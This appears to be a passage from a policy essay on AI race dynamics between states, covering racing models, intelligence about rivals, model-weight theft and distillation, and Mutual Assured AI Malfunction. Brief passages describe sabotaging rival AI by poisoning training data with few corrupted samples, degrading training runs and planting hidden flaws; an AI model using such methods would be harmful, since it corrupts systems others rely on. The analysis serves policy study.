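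Adopting AI makes the service three times as effective whatever the rival does. But when both adopt it, each learns slightly less than if neither had, so on these numbers the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* were only 0.5, each would learn 1.5, more than before, and a service would have no reason to want joint restraint for the sake of its own collection. With either value of *d*, a service that abstained alone would learn less from its older methods than it used to, because its rival would be better at catching its agents. That service would also be easier to spy on, which the calculation leaves out.

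The value of *k* depends on whether a service can trust the results. A system that invents preparations for a coup, as CSIS warns, could be worse than a slow human analyst, and a rival might deliberately feed it false data. A service could reasonably keep AI out of its final judgements, but it would find it much harder to do without AI for translation and network defence. A government that gave up developing strategic AI would have to buy the models its service needed, or accept that its rivals could search more networks and read more messages.

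## What knowing a rival's progress does to speed and safety

Accurate intelligence about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. An earlier, accurate count of Soviet missiles might have restrained the American build-up around 1960. But a government that learns its rival in AI is only a few weeks behind may decide to hurry, and one way to hurry is to skip tests and precautions. A model in which each state chooses only between competing and holding back cannot capture this effect, because it leaves out how carefully a state competes.

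### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much later work starts from. In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

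A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is therefore indifferent between the two when:

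*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *es* = Δ, or *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader takes more precautions than that, the follower will undercut it, so the leader chooses this level of safety, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To draw level, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which is worth as much to it as the leader's victory (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). With enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader fears a disaster as much as before but takes fewer precautions, because a more hostile follower will run greater risks to overtake it.

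A larger lead makes the race safer. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead would let the United States be careful. But the leader has to know how far ahead it is. A government that led by 0.5 might prepare for the worst and plan for a lead of only 0.1. The same formula would then give a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of an avoidable disaster.

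*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured developer can therefore be careful. A small subsidy can make one more likely. Helping a laggard catch up also tends to lower safety when precautions greatly reduce performance, and a laggard that catches up by theft would narrow the lead in the same way.

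### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare full information with two other cases. In one, each team knows its own capability but not the other's. In the other, a team does not know even its own, much as a laboratory may know its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, talent and resources matter more than skipped precautions. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

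| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Competition is safest in every case when teams don't know their position relative to their rivals. A team without that knowledge gains little by skimping on safety, since it may be so far ahead that it doesn't need to or so far behind that doing so wouldn't help.

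Knowing both teams' capabilities, rather than only one's own, can make the winner more likely to take risks. Take *e* = 1 and μ = 4. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2, but it wins only if the other team's is lower still, so the winner takes risks 25% of the time. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is below 1, which happens 44% of the time. The risk is higher because two strong teams that would each have been careful knowing only their own capability both cut corners when they learn they are almost level.

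But at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, full information is safer than private information. Every team is weak enough at these values to cut corners if it knows only its own capability, but a team that learned it was well ahead could take more care.

Full information is more dangerous when there are more competitors, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This matters for AI because each of the main rival states has several developers.

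### What changes when the leader can still lose

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but dropped that assumption. They apply it to two states developing a dangerous military technology, and they allow for luck. A state whose performance (capability minus safety) exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability:

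1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is close to 0, the outcome is nearly a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the outcome approaches the certainty that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Two equally capable states that know they are equal show what a difference this makes. If one of them gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *mεes*/4. It also had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a slightly more dangerous technology, which costs it *ε*/2. The two effects balance when *s* = 2/(*me*), again with a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, that gives:

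| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Safety that two equal states choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the original model, two equal teams take no precautions, because the slightest advantage decides the race. If luck matters enough, they can take full precautions even though each knows the other is its equal.

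Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this can reverse the ranking of the information conditions. In the example they plot, enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44. When *m* is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if both states know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. Below that, the opposite is true. At *m* = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time, so the reversal happens well before the winner becomes random.

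As luck matters more, states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability has less reason to change. It suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks, although it might stop trying to catch up if it knew how large the gap was. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capability, not even their own, as for each to know only its own.

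The two papers therefore disagree less than their main findings suggest. Armstrong and colleagues had found that full information can help when enmity is low, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that it does harm in a hostile and highly decisive race.

Which case fits AI probably depends on what states are racing to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when nobody is sure how to build it. Decisiveness therefore seems high in a race to release a slightly better language model, but still seems low in a race to build superintelligence. It can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could forecast when they would have enough. If AI follows the same path, learning a rival's position will become more dangerous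 toward the end of the race, when governments will also most want to know it.

Governments act on perceived rather than actual decisiveness, so a false belief that success is close and certain can cause the same corner-cutting. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the excitement over language models as an example of such hype, though it looks less like hype now.

They support their model with historical cases that do not test it well. They treat the missile gap as a race made dangerous by hidden capabilities, and the space race as one made dangerous by the public launch of Sputnik. But the same Soviet rocket contributed to both races, and Sputnik's launch also fed the fear of hidden missiles. In addition, the main danger of the missile build-up was war, while the danger in the model is that the winner's own technology fails.

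### News that something can be done

A state that learns of a rival's success also learns that the problem can be solved. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. The longer they go without a breakthrough, the more they doubt that it is. Suppose both firms start out thinking the first stage is 50% likely to be possible, and that if it is, each would take two years on average to complete it. After two years, a firm that has neither succeeded nor heard an announcement from the other should think it only 12% likely, but an announcement would raise that to 100%.

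In Song and Zhao's model, firms announce an early success to claim the reward for it. They hide a later one, hoping their rival will soon give up. A government could likewise be about to abandon a line of AI research when its spies report that a rival has made it work. The report would then persuade it to continue, prolonging a race that was about to end. The firms in the model quit when the expected profit no longer covers the cost, but a government that fears for its security would probably hold on for longer.

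### Sharing the prize or the technology

If knowing a rival's progress is dangerous mainly when enmity is high, rivals could try to lower the enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. In the Armstrong model, this makes losing less painful. If the winner gives away half its gains, and both sides value what the money pays for as highly as their own profit, the pledge halves their effective enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. States could promise something similar, but the winner might become powerful enough to break its word. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for companies.

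A leader can also offer technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states without nuclear weapons use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In the paper's model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, until a discovery produces a transformative AI and ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery that will be. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both.

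Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader guarantees that it comes first and avoids the accidents that the laggard would have caused. The laggard receives a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research, but gives up its chance of winning.

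Whether the leader can prevent a race by sharing with the laggard depends on how far ahead it is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the bargain hold. When the cost of losing is cut from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader will not share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

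Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. The leader can keep advancing while it makes the payments, then stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

Information helps here because a state can punish cheating only if it detects it, as in the RAND model's repeated game. Some bargains still hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. But Stafford and Trager examine these two problems separately, and real governments would face both at once.

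The bargain also requires the laggard to accept second place in a technology that both sides consider decisive. In the model, the laggard's worst outcome is a fixed loss, and it cannot attack the leader's laboratories. But a government that feared being disarmed or dominated might not wait to see whether the leader kept its promises. It is also unclear how two states would agree on what counts as one discovery, a practical problem that Stafford and Trager set aside.

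Without a bargain, a laggard's behavior seems to depend on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier study by the same group found that a wider gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. Showing a very hostile rival how far behind it is might therefore lead it to take more risks.

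### An experiment with 338 players

These models describe players who calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han observed real people in a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them South African.

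In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, and the average race lasted 9.56 rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

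However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. This was more likely the more often it had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe every time, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. In a ten-round race under the 90% treatment, each Unsafe choice added nine percentage points to the risk.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average in the 10% treatment and about 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small). The 10% treatment, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. They had also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of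 gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data did not support this.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But some pairs may play more aggressively than others from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han's planned analysis accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline, and it finds a much smaller effect that falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

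The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how the player began the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest a slight opposite pattern, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han examined these patterns after their predictions failed, and they caution that the results do not show cause and effect.

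The experiment also cannot show whether people would have been more or less careful if they had known less about their opponent, because players in every treatment could see their opponent's moves, earnings, risk and position after each round.

People seem to respond to how a rival behaves as well as to how advanced it is, but the formal models mostly deal with knowledge of a rival's capability. A government that learned that its rival was testing its systems thoroughly might find it easier to do the same, even if the two were equally advanced. If governments match each other's behaviour, caution could spread between them as well as risk-taking.

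These players were in a very different position from states. They decided alone and within two minutes, they could not talk to each other, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster with strategic AI could hurt everyone. Governments have advisers and more time, but they also have much more to lose by coming second. The experiment makes it more plausible that competition can lead people with no special taste for risk to take risks, but it does not show how strong the effect would be in a cabinet or a company boardroom.

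### The German bomb

The race for the first atomic bomb is a better guide to how states react to news that a rival is far from success, because one side received such news. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. That fear was a major reason the United States organised the Manhattan Project in 1942. By 1944, spending on the project had reached 0.4% of American GDP, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

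Early in 1942, the German army decided that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it reduced its role in the research. American officials did not know this, and for most of the war they were racing to build a bomb before an opponent that had largely stopped trying.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, the mission found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. They showed that the Germans had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which scientists in Chicago had managed two years earlier. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. Groves wanted more proof,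 and the mission supplied it in the spring of 1945, when it captured the last German experimental reactor and most of the leading scientists.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany was found to have given up its bomb project. In his book *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer how good it was that the United States would not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because of the news about Germany, but almost none of his colleagues followed. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

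By then the bomb had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and in September 1944, before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. Groves was also thinking about the Soviet Union. In March 1945, at his request, American aircraft bombed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, so that Soviet forces could not capture it intact.

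The news also did not make the project noticeably more careful, although the Armstrong model predicts that a team will take more care when it discovers it is far ahead. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was very improbable, but some unease remained until the first test, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The Armstrong model has one prize and a fixed set of rivals, so it cannot represent a government that loses one rival and finds another. If American officials learned today that Chinese laboratories were years behind, American companies would still be competing with each other.

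The case is strong evidence that reassuring intelligence is not enough to stop a race, but weaker evidence that it never helps. The news from Strasbourg came after the United States had built its uranium and plutonium factories and spent most of the money. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. If American leaders had learned in 1942 that the German army was losing interest, they might have given the project less money and a lower priority. But they would also have had to trust that Germany would not change course, and Groves was unwilling to rely on a much clearer finding in 1944.

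Ignorance had the opposite effect in Germany, where many physicists believed they were ahead of the Allies and felt little need to hurry. In August 1945, hidden microphones recorded ten of them in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house. When they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of them, at first refused to believe it. If German spies had reported on Los Alamos in 1943, Germany might have put more into its own programme, although it probably lacked the resources to catch up. Allied secrecy therefore helped to keep the race one-sided, while the Americans kept hurrying because German secrecy hid how far Germany had got.

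## Theft and sabotage of AI projects

The Alsos mission found out how far Germany's nuclear project had got, brought back German uranium, and gathered information that helped Groves choose the plant at Oranienburg as a target. By watching a rival's project, the Americans had learned what was worth taking or destroying. With AI, a state can use a single break-in to assess a rival's progress, steal from its project and sabotage it.

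### What a thief can take

An AI developer has several things worth stealing, and each saves the thief a different part of the work.

| What the thief takes | What it saves | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The training run and the research behind that model | Chips to run it, and the skill to build the next one |
| Algorithms and training methods | Failed experiments, and computing power on every later model | Chips, data and capable staff |
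| Chip designs | Years of engineering | Factories that can make the chips |
| A model's answers, for distillation | Much of the cost of teaching another model the same skills | A good model to start from |

A model's weights are the most complete thing a rival state can steal. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. But a state with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of a model, which matters if the copies are meant to do research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had identical models.

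A thief that steals training methods must still train its own models, but the methods help with every model it trains afterwards. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, methods eight months ahead of the thief's own would help it as much as doubling its number of chips.

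Distillation needs no break-in, only customer accounts and a very large number of questions.

### Convictions and accusations

The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government sent him. Ding's lawyers argued that the files were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them, but the jury disagreed.

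The accusations of distillation rest largely on the companies' own records. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in April a committee of the US House of Representatives called this highly likely. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that entities based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

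These claims come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Whether distillation counts as theft is also unsettled. It breaks the developers' terms of service, but the law may not treat a model's answers as the developer's property.

In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, with passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. China says it has been a target too. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's standard time. The ministry warned that the intrusion could have disrupted finance and power supplies, and treated the alleged access as possible preparation for sabotage.

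None of these cases concerns the stolen weights of a frontier model. That is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a successful thief has good reason to keep the theft secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a government-run project would need, argues that foreign powers have probably already penetrated American AI projects. TIME reported the study's conclusion that all new American AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*), though it is much easier to show that a data centre is vulnerable than that anything has been stolen from it.

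### How theft changes the race

Repeated theft limits how far ahead the leader can get. Suppose a thief copies the leader's best model once a year and needs two months to put it to use. The copy is two months old when the thief starts using it and fourteen months old just before the next one is ready. The thief is therefore never more than fourteen months behind, however slowly its own laboratories work. A shorter lead usually leaves the leader less time for precautions.

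A leading state that discovers a theft will probably tighten security and share less, which slows its own research. It may also try to move faster to rebuild its lead.

Theft can also weaken the motive to race by reducing the advantage of coming first. In the earlier example from the RAND model, coming first was worth 10 and coming second 2, and accelerating against a slower rival brought a gain of 2. A danger of 1.5 was too small to deter either country from accelerating. If theft raises the value of coming second to 6, the gain falls to 1, which is less than the danger, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. This works only if both governments expect the theft to succeed, because a leader that believes it can prevent the theft still has reason to race.

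### The Soviet atomic spies

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a state catching up by theft. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was close to a copy of the American one, as Yuli Khariton, who led its design, later acknowledged. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but they used the American design first because it was known to work.

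Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme differ. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years, so that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical, because the main constraint was a shortage of uranium, and a bomb design could not be used until there was enough material to build one. Beria also distrusted the stolen reports and showed them to very few people, so Soviet scientists had to redo much of the work to check them.

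The all-out Soviet bomb programme ran for about four years, from August 1945. If theft saved one to two years, it shortened the work by between a fifth and a third. That is a large saving, but the Soviets still needed mines, reactors and a great many skilled people. Chips play a similar role in AI to uranium. A government that steals a model's weights can skip the training run, unlike the Soviet engineers, who had to build every part of the bomb they copied. But it still needs chips to run the model widely.

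The American reaction to Soviet spying fits the pattern of guarding more and sharing less. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating how to control atomic energy. That summer Congress passed a law whose strict secrecy provisions ended atomic cooperation even with Britain. The British, who had helped build the American bomb, then made their own and tested it in 1952.

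Theft also hastened the next stage of the race. Fuchs, who had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, confessed in London in late January 1950, days before Truman announced that work on the weapon would continue. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out effort, partly because they feared that Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a head start, and Truman approved it in March. The design that Fuchs knew about turned out not to work, so the theft was worth much less than the Americans had feared.

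### The case for security and the case for leaks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, describes five levels of laboratory security. The fifth would withstand the most capable states, even if they made stealing the weights a top priority. Nevo and colleagues thought a laboratory would need years and government help to reach this level.

The first reason to aim that high is that nobody can recall a stolen model. The thief can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it, and may then lose the copy to criminals. A leader with a secure lead can give up some of it to take precautions. Security also gives the leader something to trade. In a bargain like Stafford and Trager's, the leader hands over older discoveries, which offer little to a laggard that could steal them. Defences that keep out thieves will also stop many saboteurs.

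The case for leaks is that they make a decisive lead less likely, and so less frightening. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that model theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. This is one reason they doubt that superintelligence would give its first owner world domination. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on their article replied that theft is arguably a maiming attack itself, because it narrows the gap between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

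Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want laboratories to pursue the fifth level of security. Without that level of security, rivals could see into each other's projects and would be more likely to stop a dangerous one with a cyberattack than with missiles.

But a rival cannot count on the leaks to continue. A single security improvement could revive its fear at once, perhaps just as the most powerful models were arriving. Leaks also reassure a rival only if it has the chips to use what it steals, and they alarm the leader's government. A laboratory also cannot let one foreign intelligence service steal from it while keeping everyone else out.

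Advocates of tight security often ignore that a project suddenly placed under guard looks to outsiders like a bid for dominance. A developer could prevent the most damaging theft and avoid some of this suspicion by securing its model weights while letting others see how large its computing clusters are.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed plan for living with this vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that this threat could deter both sides from trying.

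A state that follows the plan first watches for a threatening project. The main sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. The state then warns its rival. If the rival carries on, the state disrupts the project, perhaps with covert operations that degrade a training run. If that fails, it escalates to more damaging cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centres. Starting with the milder steps leaves time to negotiate. The plan also calls for data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for checks that let each side see what the other is doing.

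The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects criticism that judges MAIM by nuclear standards. It argues that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

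A state can sabotage a rival's AI without destroying anything. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports research showing that the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data. Delaney adds that China might only have to claim that it had tampered with American models. If American commanders could not rule this out, they might not trust those models in a war. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could also carry hidden flaws into American data centres, and that replacing the supply chain would take years.

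Deterrence by sabotage, as proposed under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on constant espionage. A saboteur has to know which cluster is doing the dangerous work, how far it has got and whether the last attack succeeded. The access needed to learn this may also let a spy steal the model's weights. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that there is a fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. Under MAIM, each government would therefore have to tolerate spying that could help a rival overtake it.

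The plan also makes defence look aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and refuses to be transparent, despite warnings and limited sabotage, others will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. But a company may harden its data centres against criminals, or against the thefts described above. From outside, this may look the same as hardening with belligerent intent, which is Jervis's problem again.

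### Objections and replies

The essay in AI Frontiers argues that states cannot observe each other well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new algorithm altogether, just as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in January 2025. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 large projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises 90% of those but misreads 10% of the rest, it will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms will be right.

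Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this danger to superintelligence itself, not to MAIM. They argue that states would spy and consider attacking even if nobody had named the practice. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that governments could carry out the plan safely.

Deciding when to act is also difficult. Wildeford and Delaney see nothing in AI development that both sides would recognise as clearly as a missile launch. A state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable threshold, and that vague thresholds can deter too. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede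 that "AGI" means too little to work as a threshold.

A rival's ability to respond also depends on how long a recursion would last. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that it could be over within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Even if they are right, a rival would need to notice the recursion early, which would be difficult because the data centre would look the same as before.

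A target might also move training underground, spread it across many sites, or rebuild what an attacker destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are currently too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would slow the target down in the race. This reply is strong for now, but it would weaken if better algorithms let a small site do the work of a large one.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the costs would be high enough, because a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on and is sabotaged. Let V be the value of finishing, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *c* all the other costs of racing. Carrying on is worth (1 − *q*)V − *c*, and stopping is worth nothing. If V is 100 and *q*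 is 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 − *c*, so sabotage that works nine times out of ten deters the state only if *c* is more than 10.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. It would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They still expect that no state would continue if it met a strong response. The first part of this answer is more convincing, but slowing a race is less than the original plan was supposed to achieve.

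The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as governments understand what is at stake, and they compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

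All this assumes that a rival expects superintelligence to leave it powerless. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He gives a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets there alone. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15%, and raising each gives 39%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they illustrate that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is plausible.

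### Preventive attack

If sabotage fell short, a government might consider bombing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. If the strike disarms the enemy with probability π, costs I to launch and brings destruction D if it fails, success has to be worth at least:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I at 1 and D at 100, this threshold is about 12 when π is 0.9 and 910 when π is 0.1. Forces that can survive a strike therefore deter one. The paper argues that an AGI race has no such deterrent, because the side that comes second loses everything and cannot retaliate. However, bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres leaves its nuclear weapons intact, so the attacker would still have to fear retaliation.

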